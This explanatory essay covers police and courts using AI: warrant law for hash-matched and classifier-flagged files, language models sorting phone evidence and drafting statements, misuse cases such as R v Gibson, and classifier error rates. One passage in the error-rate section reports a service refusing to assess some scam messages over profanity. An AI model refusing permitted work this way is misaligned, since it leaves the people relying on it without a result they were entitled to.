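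These methods go wrong in different ways. Courts have quoted odds of one in 9,223,372,036,854,775,808 that two different files will share a hash. That number is exactly 2 to the power of 63, so it appears to be calculated from the length of the hash rather than from errors counted in any company's system. It also covers only the matching step, not the reviewer's original judgment of the picture. If the reviewer misjudged that picture, a perfect match will repeat the mistake for everyone who has a copy.

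Such mistakes do happen. Thacker cites *United States v. Holmes* (2024), in which Facebook reported a match, an FBI agent opened two images without a warrant, and the match turned out not to meet the federal definition of abuse material. In another case, a man named Lawshe was criminally charged after two reports about images in his cloud storage. He later got the charges dropped and sued Verizon and its cloud supplier. According to a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit*, the court rejected his claims over the first report, which rested on a hash match tagged "apparent CSAM", but allowed his claims over the second to proceed.

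When a classifier flags a picture, no reviewer has judged it. The report's reliability therefore depends entirely on the classifier's precision, which tends to be low where genuine cases are rare.

### The parcel and the film box

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so Google needs no warrant to scan its own servers. Under the private search doctrine, police without a warrant may repeat the company's search but may not go beyond it.

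Two Supreme Court cases about parcels show how far government agents can go without a warrant after a private search. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx workers opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called in federal agents. The agents could reopen it because there was a "virtual certainty" that they would find nothing else of significance. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a shipment of films went to the wrong recipient, who read the explicit descriptions on the boxes and held one film up to the light but couldn't make it out. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector. That went further than the private search, so they needed a warrant.

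When software matches a file to a known picture, someone at the company has seen that picture, but not in the suspect's account. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth in *United States v. Miller* (2020) let police open such files without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). It found that an agent learns much more by looking at a file than from the match alone, and held that Google's earlier look at other people's files did not affect Wilson's privacy in his own. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth in *United States v. Maher* (2024), which concerned an image in a Google email account. In its view, police can use a match to help get a warrant, but not in place of one.

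Two opinions from 2026 contain the fullest arguments. Thacker, writing for the Fourth Circuit in March, required a warrant, while Newsom (2026), writing for the Eleventh Circuit in *United States v. Brillhart* in July, did not.

Thacker compares a digital file to a sealed envelope and its hash to only a serial number, so an officer cannot describe what is inside without opening it. She also argues that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so Lowers could not have complained if police had searched a stranger's account. By the same logic, in her view, Google's look at a stranger's file cannot have taken away Lowers's privacy in his own.

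Newsom replies that a hash is unlike the description on a film box, because a computer calculates it from the same data that produce the picture. The match shows that the suspect has the same file that a person at Google judged illegal, which he considers personal enough. He adds that a private search is limited by which files the company checked, not by how closely the police look at them.

Both judges overstate their case about the hash. Newsom writes that it "is the content", but nobody can rebuild a photograph from 32 characters. Thacker is right that the string reveals nothing by itself, but a detective also learns that it matches a file some reviewer marked as abuse. The judges mainly disagree about whether police need a warrant to confirm what they are already nearly sure of. Newsom thinks near-certainty is enough to proceed without one. Thacker relies on the old rule that no amount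 of probable cause lets police open a closed container without a warrant, so better software would not remove the need for one.

The judges also had different evidence. In *Brillhart*, an investigator and a Google records custodian testified about how hashes work, and nobody contradicted them. In *Lowers*, the prosecutors had told the trial court that no hearing was necessary. When an appeals judge asked which expert had supplied the odds of one in 9.2 quintillion, the government's lawyer conceded that none had. The only evidence was a Google employee's affidavit that the system finds "exact or very similar" images, which hardly supports those odds. Thacker held that the government must prove the technology reliable. The Sixth Circuit had left it to the defendant to prove the technology unreliable, a heavy burden for someone who cannot inspect Google's database.

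The police in *Lowers* could easily have avoided the problem. Google's reviewers had looked at 31 of the 156 files, and the detective was free to open any of those, but she opened three of the other 125.

### When nobody has judged the picture

Newsom's opinion is about as favourable to the police as any so far, but its reasoning does not extend well to a classifier. He stressed that a person at Google had already judged the image in Brillhart's account, and he expressly left open whether a private search needs human involvement. His test is virtual certainty, which a classifier's estimate will rarely reach. He rejected the comparison to the film boxes in *Walter* because a hash does not describe a file, but a classifier's label does. The label "probable abuse image" is much like the writing on those boxes, from which the FBI could also tell what was probably inside.

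The government can reply that a language model that processes images could describe each flagged picture in writing, or summarise a flagged chat. An officer who had read the description or summary would learn less from opening the file than an officer who had only a hash, which partly answers Thacker's complaint. But this works only if the text is accurate, and the officer cannot know that without opening the file.

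The closest ruling so far is in Johnson's case. Because Google's video tool accepts near matches, Judge Pan could not tell whether his videos were identical to anything a reviewer had seen. She knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search, and her court declined to be the first. A classifier's flag should be even weaker grounds for a search, because it lacks the human judgement about a similar file that supports a near match.

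In *State v. Gasper* (2026), Wisconsin's highest court let police watch a video without a warrant after Snapchat's software flagged it, though nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had viewed it. The court may already have gone further than Pan realised. The software was PhotoDNA, according to Lexipol, a company that trains police officers. PhotoDNA can recognise resized or lightly edited copies, so a flag does not prove that two files are identical. Lexipol still advises officers to get a warrant before viewing a file flagged by software.

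Gasper has asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. Wisconsin at first chose not to respond, but the justices requested a response and listed the petition for their conference of 28 September 2026, according to the docket in *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026). A ruling on matched files might not settle the question for classifiers. If the Court adopted Thacker's view, a classifier's flag would fail too, but if it adopted Newsom's, the question in his footnote would remain open.

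Crimes that depend on context are harder still. Park (2025), in the Columbia Law Review, discusses the Cooper Davis Act, a bill that would make platforms report certain drug crimes, and contrasts the software for detecting those crimes with the software for detecting abuse images. An abuse image is illegal for almost anyone to possess, but "Don't tell your mum" may come from a predator or from an uncle planning a surprise party, and only the rest of the conversation will show which. An officer who opens the chat to check the flag will read all of it, including the family's unrelated messages.

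### Asking a judge first

If a flag does not entitle police to open a file, they can ask a judge for a warrant. That requires only probable cause, a much lower standard that means a fair probability of finding evidence. Devin's Digest (2026) reproduces a May 2026 appeals ruling against a man named Johnsen, who complained that officers had relied on hash matches without viewing any of his files. The court answered that requiring someone to look first would amount to demanding certainty. A flag from a classifier that is right six times in ten is nowhere near virtual certainty, so it could be too weak to let police open a file on their own authority, but six in ten could well be a fair probability and therefore enough for a warrant.

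Warrants also seem easy to get. The American Spectator's *What Google Finds, the Government Sees*, an opinion piece that favours requiring them, cites a Harvard study in which judges approved 93 per cent on first submission. There is usually no hurry about the file itself, since the police already have a copy. The files in *Lowers* had existed for more than seven months before the detective looked at them. Even with 21.3 million reports a year, the paperwork seems manageable, because police need a warrant only for cases they choose to pursue, and a single application covered all of Johnson's flagged videos.

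Companies could remove much of the difficulty by having an employee look at the files before reporting them. A Google employee had done this in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State v. Rauch Sharak*, so the defendant had to argue instead that Google was acting for the government. But companies have good reason to spare employees from looking at the pictures, and this is one of the main reasons they use software.

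A quick warrant is a safeguard only if the judge has something to assess. In *United States v. Braun*, decided in August 2026, the Seventh Circuit treated Microsoft and Google like informants whose past tips had proved reliable. The full opinion, in Law.co's *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026), shows that the agent swore that similar information from internet companies had been accurate before. That is reasonable support for hash matches, but a company's record with matches gives a judge very little information about its new classifier, just as a witness who is good at recognising faces may be bad at guessing ages. If an affidavit says only that Google has been reliable, the judge could trust the classifier without evidence that it is accurate. A judge would need to know which method produced the flag and how often that method's earlier flags proved correct.

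Searching a home is far more intrusive than opening a file, yet some judges would allow a warrant to search the home before anyone has looked at the file, as Johnsen's court did. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026), Justice Crawford thought in *Gasper* that the police should have had a warrant to watch the video, but that the match and the subscriber's details were enough to justify searching the home even if nobody had watched it.

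When software flags a file as an exact match, little is lost if police skip the warrant to open the file and go straight to a warrant for the home. When a classifier flags it, police who skip that step may seize a family's computers before anyone notices that the picture shows a rash. A detective who first got a warrant for the file alone would have found the mistake before searching the home. If courts made it harder to open a file than to enter a house, police would have a reason to search the house first. The government's concession in *Braun* that a CyberTip alone is not probable cause to search the home at the internet address offers some protection. The court found probable cause based on the companies' reliability, a file name that suggested abuse, and a 2015 report that Braun's son had seen him chatting online with very young girls.

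### Winning the argument and losing the motion

Even when a defendant shows that the police needed a warrant, courts often refuse to exclude the evidence. Courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, so they make exceptions where they think exclusion would deter little. These exceptions have had a large effect on outcomes in the federal appeals courts.

| Case | May police open a matched file without a warrant? | What happened to the evidence |
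|---|---|---|
| *Reddick* (5th Cir. 2018) | Yes | Admitted |
| *Miller* (6th Cir. 2020) | Yes | Admitted |
| *Wilson* (9th Cir. 2021) | No | Excluded |
| *Maher* (2d Cir. 2024) | No | Admitted, because police acted in good faith |
| *Lowers* (4th Cir. 2026) | No | Admitted, because its link to the illegal search was too remote |
| *Brillhart* (11th Cir. 2026) | Yes | Admitted |
| *Johnson* (D.C. Cir. 2026) | Not decided | Admitted, because of a magistrate's later approval and good faith |
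| *Braun* (7th Cir. 2026) | Not decided | Admitted, because the rest of the affidavit was enough |

In Johnson's case, Detective Sullivan had already opened the first few videos when a prosecutor told him to apply for a warrant to view them. The magistrate agreed that he had shown probable cause but refused to sign, saying that no warrant was necessary. Sullivan then watched the rest. Pan's court assumed that his first viewing had been illegal but upheld the conviction because he had later relied on the magistrate's advice.

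Good faith could readily excuse searches based on a classifier's flag. An officer can more easily claim an honest mistake where the law is unsettled, and the law on these flags is among the least settled in this area. The first defendants to show that such a search was unlawful may therefore gain nothing from it. The excuse should weaken as rulings accumulate, and Crawford already thought that the police in *Gasper* had enough warning.

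Another argument could make the distinction between matches and classifiers irrelevant. Most platforms' terms of service let them review users' files and pass them on. The trial judge in *Lowers* thought that such terms removed any reasonable expectation of privacy, in which case police would need no warrant however the software had chosen the file. Thacker disagreed and compared the user to a hotel guest, who expects a housekeeper to come in but not the police. The Seventh Circuit ruled against the defendant Adam Blocker on this issue in May 2026. His lawyers, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026), have asked the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to decide whether agreeing to such terms permits a warrantless search. They rely on *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which the Court held that people do not give up their privacy against the government merely by using their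 phones in the ordinary way. If Blocker loses, police could open the parent's photograph of the rash without a warrant because the parent accepted the terms when setting up the account.

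## What happens when a model reviews the evidence or helps prepare a case?

A seized phone can hold tens of thousands of messages, and a jail may have hundreds of hours of recorded calls from one prisoner. Some detectives now use language models to find the relevant parts, and some also use them to write the statements and summaries that prosecutors and judges read.

### From a phone download to a shortlist

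Suppose a judge grants a warrant for the phone of the boy with the tripod, and police copy 60,000 messages from it. A keyword search for "gun" would miss most slang words for a gun. Newer search tools avoid this problem by converting each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the detective's question in the same way and returns perhaps the fifty closest matches. A model may then write an answer from those fifty messages, in which case a message ranked lower cannot affect the answer, even if it is important to the case.

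Other tools send every message to a model in batches, with a prompt describing the suspected crime, and the model marks each one relevant or not relevant. A model can also summarise what the suspect said to each contact, or suggest links, for example that "Dex" on the suspect's phone is the "Dexter" in a witness interview. For interviews and jail calls, a program first transcribes the speech, and every later step depends on that transcript.

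*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists fifteen tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models within five years. Forces are already trying out many of them. Several are in effect classification, such as ranking frames of body-camera video by importance, picking out passages where witnesses support each other, and answering the questions on a domestic abuse risk form. A model can also list the "points to prove", the elements of an offence that a witness statement does not yet cover. If the model overlooks a sentence that proves one of these elements, an officer may wrongly conclude that the case is too weak to charge.

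Calder and colleagues found little research on how such tools perform in policing. The main exception is an evaluation of ADA, which Hertfordshire Constabulary tested as a proof of concept. ADA uses language models to turn a witness interview into a draft of the standard police witness statement. The evaluators interviewed users and compared the tool's statements with human-written ones, but the two sets came from different interviews. The comparison therefore cannot show whether ADA or an officer would leave more out of the same witness's account.

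Other forces have used general office software. Derbyshire Constabulary approved Microsoft Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). The force barred officers from entering operational, sensitive or personal data. Almost everything in a case file is one of these, so officers who followed the rule could ask Copilot to shorten a policy document but not a witness interview, even though it would have been more useful for casework.

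### The message nobody excluded

Suppose the detective's prompt tells the model to mark a message relevant if it relates to a planned attack on the school. The model marks "gonna light up the gym friday" and "nobody will ever forget it". It rejects a message asking a cousin to lend him a tripod, and a long argument with a classmate about whether the dance needs blue or purple lights. Both rejections are defensible because neither conversation is about an attack, but those conversations are also the best evidence that the boy is innocent.

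The detective opens the relevant folder and reads two hundred messages. A model summarises that folder for the prosecutor. In England and Wales, police also draw up a schedule of relevant material they do not plan to use, and the prosecutor works from it to decide what the defence should get. Messages the police treat as irrelevant do not go on the schedule. Everyone involved has made decisions without seeing the lighting messages. They are still in the download, and the boy can tell his lawyer to look for them. But if the messages that would clear him were on somebody else's phone, he might not know they existed.

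Calder and colleagues warn that a badly designed prompt can cause omissions like this at the intelligence stage. The fault here was in the prompt, which the model followed. A second prompt asking for innocent explanations would probably have turned up the tripod. Investigators in England and Wales have a duty to pursue reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from a suspect as well as towards one, and running the second prompt would be part of that duty.

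An officer could also check the rejected pile by reading a random sample. If the officer reads n messages and finds nothing relevant, the share of relevant messages in the pile is probably below about 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence). A clean sample of 300 therefore puts the share below one per cent. But one per cent of the 59,800 rejected messages is 598, and the boy needs only two or three. The sample can show that the tool is not wildly wrong without ruling out that the pile contains something important.

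The risk grows when one tool works on the output of another. Imagine that a transcription program correctly captures 95 per cent of the important remarks in a set of jail calls, a classifier marks 90 per cent of those as relevant, and a summary includes 90 per cent of what the classifier marked. If the errors are independent, the share that reaches the detective is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

so nearly a quarter of the important remarks are gone, although no single tool performed badly. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A mumbled remark may be hard for every tool, for instance, and nobody can work out the combined loss by multiplying three test results. Calder and colleagues add that a chain may be hard to spot at all, as when an officer runs an interview through Google Translate before asking a model to write the statement.

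Some omissions come from safety features. Companies train commercial models to avoid offensive language, so a model may drop or soften a witness's swearing. This matters in a criminal case because the exact words of a threat, or of what an officer said during an arrest, can determine whether there was an offence.

### An invented woman with brown hair

One of ADA's draft statements said a woman was of average height with brown hair, but the witness had not described her in the interview. Calder and colleagues use this as the first of 42 examples of how 17 kinds of risk could affect a case.

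If nobody notices the invented description and the suspect has brown hair, the witness now appears to have described her. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which makes the more serious charging decisions, asks whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction. The invented description could make a weak case appear to meet that test. The suspect's own lawyer, reading the same statement, may advise her to plead guilty.

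The invented description of hair could help to convict an innocent person, but if the mistake comes out at trial, it could help the defence get a guilty person acquitted. The defence barrister asks the witness why her statement contains a description she never gave, and the jury may start to doubt what she did say. Even if an officer catches the error at once, Calder and colleagues think the faulty draft should go on the schedule of unused material, where the defence could use it to suggest that the witness had changed her story.

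This mistake is also easy to miss. TechSpot describes an AI-generated police report in Utah that said an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up the soundtrack of a Disney film playing in the background. Someone caught that error before the report was submitted. An invented woman of average height with brown hair is much more dangerous, because she could easily be real.

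Another of their examples concerns cases that never reach trial. Police summarise the case before a charging decision, and if the defendant pleads guilty, the prosecution relies on that summary at sentencing. An invented detail in a witness statement can pass into the summary, then into what the prosecutor tells the judge, and so affect the sentence. It may also affect the offender's risk assessment, category of prison and chances of parole. Calder and colleagues cite official figures showing that 73 per cent of cases in the magistrates' courts and 61 per cent in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea. In most cases, then, no witness gives evidence at a trial and no barrister can question them about the invented detail.

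The examples are mostly scenarios, and Calder and colleagues did not measure how often any of them happens. Their paper is most useful as a list of places to look, and they describe it in a footnote as, in effect, a crib sheet for defence lawyers.

### *R v Gibson*

In September 2026 the Court of Appeal in England dealt with a case in which an officer had used a model to influence a sentence. The defendant, Jerome Gibson, 23, had appeared at Nottingham Crown Court that January. The local news site West Bridgford Wire reported that he had agreed a plea deal. He admitted two counts of criminal damage and threatening a woman with a knife. He also admitted inflicting grievous bodily harm on a police officer, whose shoulder he had dislocated in a separate incident. The judge sentenced him to three years and eight months in prison.

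At that hearing the prosecution relied on a victim personal statement, in which a victim tells the court how a crime has affected her. Dolan and Hill (2026) report in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that, to produce this one, a police officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The officer wanted it to focus on the knife offence but also cover "the abuse as a whole", and to be written "so that it meets the higher harm category for sentencing". The officer also quoted from the sentencing guideline and told Copilot that the goal was the highest sentence and a statement that would make a judge weep.

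Gibson sought to appeal against his sentence, partly on the ground that the prosecution had used a statement prepared with AI. The Court of Appeal called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and held that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, and that no such statement "should ever be relied on in a criminal case". But Gibson lost on this point. The sentencing judge seems to have recognised the statement as rhetoric, and had taken only a few facts from it, namely that Gibson wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. She had said both things in her interview, and the Court was satisfied that Copilot had not invented them and that the statement had not lengthened the sentence.

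The Court could compare the statement with the transcript to check whether particular facts matched the victim's account, but this could not show why the officer had written the statement that way. Officers often write statements for witnesses, quite properly, and a statement may be moving simply because the victim has suffered a great deal. The prompt ruled out that innocent explanation because it showed that the officer had chosen the harm category first and then requested a text to fit it.

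English sentencing guidelines sort offences into categories of harm, and the judge is supposed to read the evidence and pick the category. Here the officer reversed that process, giving the model the category and getting back evidence designed to make the judge pick it. Checking the statement's facts would not fully expose this, because a writer can push a reader towards "higher harm" with true facts, by choosing what to put first and what to leave out. The request to cover "the abuse as a whole" is an example. Prosecutors had also charged Gibson with controlling and coercive behaviour, but that was not one of the four offences for which the judge sentenced him.

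Dolan and Hill, who are barristers, argue that the problem was the officer's corruption of the evidence and that AI was only the means. They are largely right, since an unscrupulous officer could have written an emotive statement by hand. Using AI was quicker, but it also left a record of the motive, because the officer typed that the aim was to get the longest possible sentence. Officers who embellish statements themselves do not normally write that down. Prompts are therefore valuable to the defence, if it can obtain them under disclosure law. Calder and colleagues make the related point that missing prompts could lead a court to ask whose version of events a generated statement gives.

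The result in *Gibson* also depended on a judge who noticed the rhetoric and was clear about which facts mattered. Eight days later, an Arizona appeals court reached the opposite result in *State v. Horcasitas*, where the sentencing judge had been less careful. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) describes a video, made for the victim's family, in which an AI-generated likeness of the dead man forgave his killer. Everybody in court knew the video was artificial, but the judge praised it as genuine, treated the forgiveness as coming from the victim's heart, and imposed ten and a half years. The appeals court could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but it found that the judge had relied on it and ordered a new sentencing. The judge in *Gibson* had relied only on things the victim really said. If a judge were moved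 by a generated statement without saying so, and gave only brief reasons, an appeals court would have little evidence that the statement had affected the sentence.

English judges do not always stop a case because someone used AI. In *Rex v FGD*, reported by the Law Gazette, a trial judge halted a rape prosecution because the complainant had used AI to help her prepare for court. The Court of Appeal allowed the prosecution's appeal, called for rules on AI in criminal proceedings, and thought the case "unlikely to be an isolated example".

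Gibson's case may not be isolated. The officer has left frontline duties and is under investigation over this and other cases. Dolan and Hill do not name the officer's force.

### Two inquiries in Derbyshire

In June 2026 Derbyshire Constabulary announced a criminal investigation into an officer suspected of perverting the course of justice. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the officer is alleged to have used AI to create evidential material in a number of cases. The force had taken the officer off frontline duties but had not arrested anyone. The Crown Prosecution Service was contacting defence lawyers and courts about cases that might be affected. A week earlier Alex Murray, who leads the national police AI centre, had said he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse, but he confirmed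 that several forces had been told to stop using AI to draft court statements.

Unnamed sources told reporters that the officer, a detective who had worked on rape cases, used a chatbot to write victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, according to Irish Legal News' *Police officer suspended after allegedly using AI to bias evidence in rape cases*. The detective allegedly asked it for statements with as much impact as possible and for material likely to support a charge. One source said the officer used "good-sounding words" to reach outcomes the officer thought were justified. Prosecutors are reviewing a number of rape convictions but have not said how many. Perverting the course of justice requires intent, so the prompts, if investigators have recovered them, may matter more than the documents the chatbot produced.

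A separate inquiry by the IOPC, the police watchdog, concerns the use of AI to make decisions rather than to create evidence. The force reviewed a senior detective's use of AI and referred the matter in June 2026, and the inquiry began in August. TechSpot reports that the detective allegedly used Copilot between May 2025 and June 2026 to formulate policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions during criminal investigations. The detective is also accused of entering sensitive case information, which the force's conditions prohibited. The IOPC has served a notice of gross misconduct but has made no finding.

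If the allegations about decisions are true, the damage could be harder to trace than the damage from a false witness statement, which a lawyer can compare with the recording of the interview. A "policy decision" in British policing is usually a choice about how to run an investigation, such as dropping a line of inquiry. Senior detectives record their reasons so that others can review them, but a model can produce a sensible reason for almost any choice. Someone reviewing the file a year later might be judging a reason the detective never had, with no recording to check it against.

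### The case for letting a model read

These problems don't mean that police should go back to reading everything themselves, which they never did. Calder and colleagues, who say they paid little attention to benefits, give the example of searching a huge amount of video for a person on a bicycle. The tool may miss some frames, but if a search by hand would take weeks that nobody can spare, police would find none without it. They also point out that people leave things out of statements too, and that using a tool may make officers more alert to omissions.

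Derbyshire's "policing boss" called AI a global threat but argued that a force so short of money could not keep up with its workload otherwise (Bisknell, 2026, *Derbyshire Policing boss warns of the “global threat” from AI*). That argument would be more persuasive with evidence that the tools save time overall. Hertfordshire's trial of ADA created extra work for disclosure officers and prosecutors, who had to deal with every version of each transcript and statement. Still, faster review would help defendants as well as police. A person in custody awaiting trial would benefit greatly if a detective found the message that clears him in the first week rather than the tenth month.

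Human review of evidence can fail badly. In December 2017, the rape trial of Liam Allan, a student, collapsed in London after the defence received tens of thousands of messages from the complainant's phone, some of which seriously undermined the case against him. The police had held the download since well before the trial. A modern search tool could probably have found those messages in minutes. It could also have searched again with little extra work whenever the defence raised a new point, whereas an officer is unlikely to reread 40,000 messages each time the defence asks.

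This argument is much stronger for search than for drafting. When a tool returns the original message, the detective can read it and the defence can test it. If the tool writes a statement or summary instead, somebody has to check it against the original, which uses up much of the time saved. Calder and colleagues suggest that developers and users should ask why a tool cannot present the information in its raw form, which is usually possible for phone messages.

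But search helps the accused only if someone searches on his behalf. An officer who believes the complainant may never ask the tool for evidence that she is mistaken. The defence lawyer knows the client's side of the story and would look for that evidence, but the police have the phone. If the defence could run its own searches on the same phone data, with suitable protection for the complainant's private messages, the tool would be far more likely to find what the police did not look for.

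## How often are the models wrong, and do human reviewers notice?

ICE has published no error rate for the language model that sorts its web tips, and the FBI has published none for its lead value score or its AI summaries of phone calls. The lack of published error rates predates language models. In *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues (2024) complained to the research arm of the US Department of Justice that many developers of predictive tools do not share reliability figures with the government, let alone with the people affected.

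The available evidence therefore comes from researchers who have run language models on similar texts. Their tests suggest that the models are good at recognising texts that contain nothing of interest, but much worse at judging texts that might contain something.

### A test on British police logs

The published test closest to police triage, Relins and Birks's *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), used 2,977 real incident logs from one area of a British police force. Control room staff and officers type these logs while an incident unfolds, so the logs are full of shorthand. The researchers wanted to know how many incidents involved mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. They had to keep the logs on a secure computer, so they could only use a small version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. They first trained it on 10,000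 examples of a larger model doing the same task on police reports from Boston.

The model looked for up to two quotations that pointed to, say, homelessness. If it found any, the researchers used a second prompt to rate how strong the evidence was. They ran every segment of text five times and combined the answers into "no evidence", "uncertain" or "strong evidence". A reviewer then checked 250 segments, chosen to include plenty of doubtful ones. The last two columns of the table count a log as flagged if its label was "uncertain" or "strong evidence".

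| Indicator | "No evidence" labels the reviewer upheld | "Strong evidence" labels the reviewer upheld | Logs the model flagged | Estimate after correcting for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 126 of 131 | 57 of 57 | 29.4% | 22.9% |
| Substance misuse | 165 of 166 | 16 of 34 | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Alcohol dependence | 169 of 170 | 25 of 26 | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Homelessness | 171 of 171 | 29 of 29 | 9.7% | 2.9% |

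The "uncertain" labels caused most of the errors. The reviewer agreed with only five of 50 segments given that label for homelessness. A stay in a hotel or hospital was enough to produce a flag. After correction, an estimated 87 of the 290 logs flagged for homelessness contained real signs of it, a precision of roughly 30 per cent.

Relins and Birks conclude that such a model can help estimate how common a problem is, because its errors are regular enough to correct in bulk. This correction doesn't work on a single label, and they argue strongly against using the labels to triage or prioritise individual cases.

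Over-flagging may persist even if a police force uses a far larger model than the British researchers did. *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins, Birks and Lloyd, 2024), the earlier Boston study, compared several models with human coders on 500 police narratives. The largest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, labelled 48 narratives "inconclusive" for substance misuse where the humans had found nothing. The British results may also slightly overstate the model's accuracy, since a single reviewer checked the labels and knew the model's answers.

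Models also over-flag outside policing. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) counted 786 wrong answers about how urgently a patient needed care, and 763 of them overstated the urgency. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) found that a model specially trained to detect fraud wrongly flagged 60.2 per cent of harmless messages. In the same study, one service refused to assess nearly 4 per cent of the scam messages because of "inappropriate content" such as profanity. Threats contain a lot of swearing, so a police force needs to know where a tip goes when the model refuses to label it.

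### Facts are easier than judgements

Models do much better when the answer is a matter of fact. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) tested software on police narratives of Texas road crashes, using 2,416 judgements by people who had not seen the software's answers. The main model, Jev, returns probabilities instead of text. It scored 0.908 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of genuine cases found. One of two leading language models scored 0.059 higher, and the other did about as well as Jev.

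Partner abuse is harder. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 475 posts from an online relationship forum, each rewritten to cover every combination of the couple's genders. When both partners were women, OpenAI's model found abuse in 15 per cent of posts and Meta's Llama 4 found it in 40 per cent. The study had no reference labels, so it could not show which figure was closer to the truth. But the two models must have disagreed about at least a quarter of the posts, and at least one of them was wrong each time. All four models found abuse of male victims less often when the partner was a woman than when the partner was a man, although the stories were otherwise the same.

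A study of emergency calls points to the same weakness. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, asked 11 models to assign one of five police priorities to invented calls. Each call came in two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether a man who left a backpack in a subway station wore Muslim dress. These details shifted the priority mainly when the seriousness of the incident was unclear, and mattered little when the call itself settled the question. (Dialect is another such cue, and a harder one to remove from a text.)

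This is awkward for police, because unclear tips are the ones they most need help with. Any officer can rank "he is in the corridor with a gun". The tip about the boy who will "light up the gym" is hard to rank because its meaning depends on facts it leaves out.

### Ten thousand tips

Suppose a police force receives 10,000 tips, of which 100 are genuine. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of the genuine tips and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. These figures are invented, but the accuracy rates are good enough for a supplier to advertise.

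| | Genuine | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 90 divided by 585, or about 15 per cent. More generally, if b is the base rate, s the share of genuine cases that the classifier catches and f the false positive rate, then

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

With b at 0.01, harmless tips outnumber genuine ones 99 to 1, so false flags can outnumber correct ones even if the model flags only a small share of the harmless tips. To raise precision to 50 per cent while still catching 90 genuine tips, the force would have to cut the false positive rate from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

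Overall accuracy, which a supplier might prefer to quote, can be high even for a program that catches nobody. The classifier labels 9,495 of the 10,000 tips correctly, so it is 95 per cent accurate, but a program that labelled every tip harmless would be 99 per cent accurate. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) makes this point about its own data, which contained 381 ordinary computer logs and four that showed a threat, so a model that never reported a threat could have scored almost perfectly.

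Real results can be better than the invented ones. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of conversations with a mental health chatbot, clinicians labelled 600 conversations without knowing how a language model had classified them. They found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, the same base rate of one in a hundred. The model flagged all six and wrongly flagged five others. Its false positive rate was below 1 per cent, but only 6 of its 11 flags were correct. Because there were so few genuine cases, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 54 per cent.

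A classifier whose flags are right 15 per cent of the time may be quite acceptable for ordering a queue. If an officer needs two minutes to read a tip, reading all 10,000 takes 333 hours. Reading the 585 flagged tips takes under 20 hours and covers nine-tenths of the genuine ones. A false alarm takes two minutes to read, and the person named in the tip never learns of it. This reasoning assumes that somebody reads the other 9,415 tips later. If nobody does, nobody investigates the ten genuine tips among them.

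The same figures are very weak grounds for arrest. Police who arrested everyone named in a flagged tip would arrest 495 harmless people to catch 90. American courts do not put a percentage on probable cause, but it is hard to see how a 15 per cent chance alone could amount to a fair probability.

The flag can still be a useful start, because an officer can gather more evidence. Before any further inquiry, the odds that a flagged tip is genuine are 90 to 495, or 1 to 5.5. If the officer calls the school and learns something that is ten times as common in genuine cases as in harmless ones, the odds become 10 to 5.5, a chance of about 65 per cent. This works only if the new fact comes from a source other than a model's summary of the same tip. The call may well lower the chance instead, if a teacher mentions the dance.

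### The answers nobody has

The table above is easy to draw up because the example specifies which tips were genuine. A real force that followed up only the flagged tips would never see the ten genuine ones that weren't flagged. Even a random sample of 300 of the 9,415 unflagged tips would have about a 72 per cent chance of containing none of them. Reviewers also may not be able to tell whether a tip was genuine by reading it.

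Police can't always tell whether a tip was right by following it up. If they visit a teenager and no attack follows, he may never have planned one, or the visit may have stopped him. As police get better at preventing attacks, more of the correct tips will look like false alarms.

Every force records arrests, but they are a poor measure of whether the classifier was right. An officer who visits about a threat and finds drugs will make an arrest that has nothing to do with the threat. A boy who really was planning an attack may hide the gun and deny everything, and his case will look like a false alarm. The classifier's label also affects how many arrests are made. Officers who read "urgent threat" will go sooner and search harder, so they will make more arrests than if the same tip had a milder label. A force that checked the label against arrests would therefore be partly measuring the label's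 own effect on officers.

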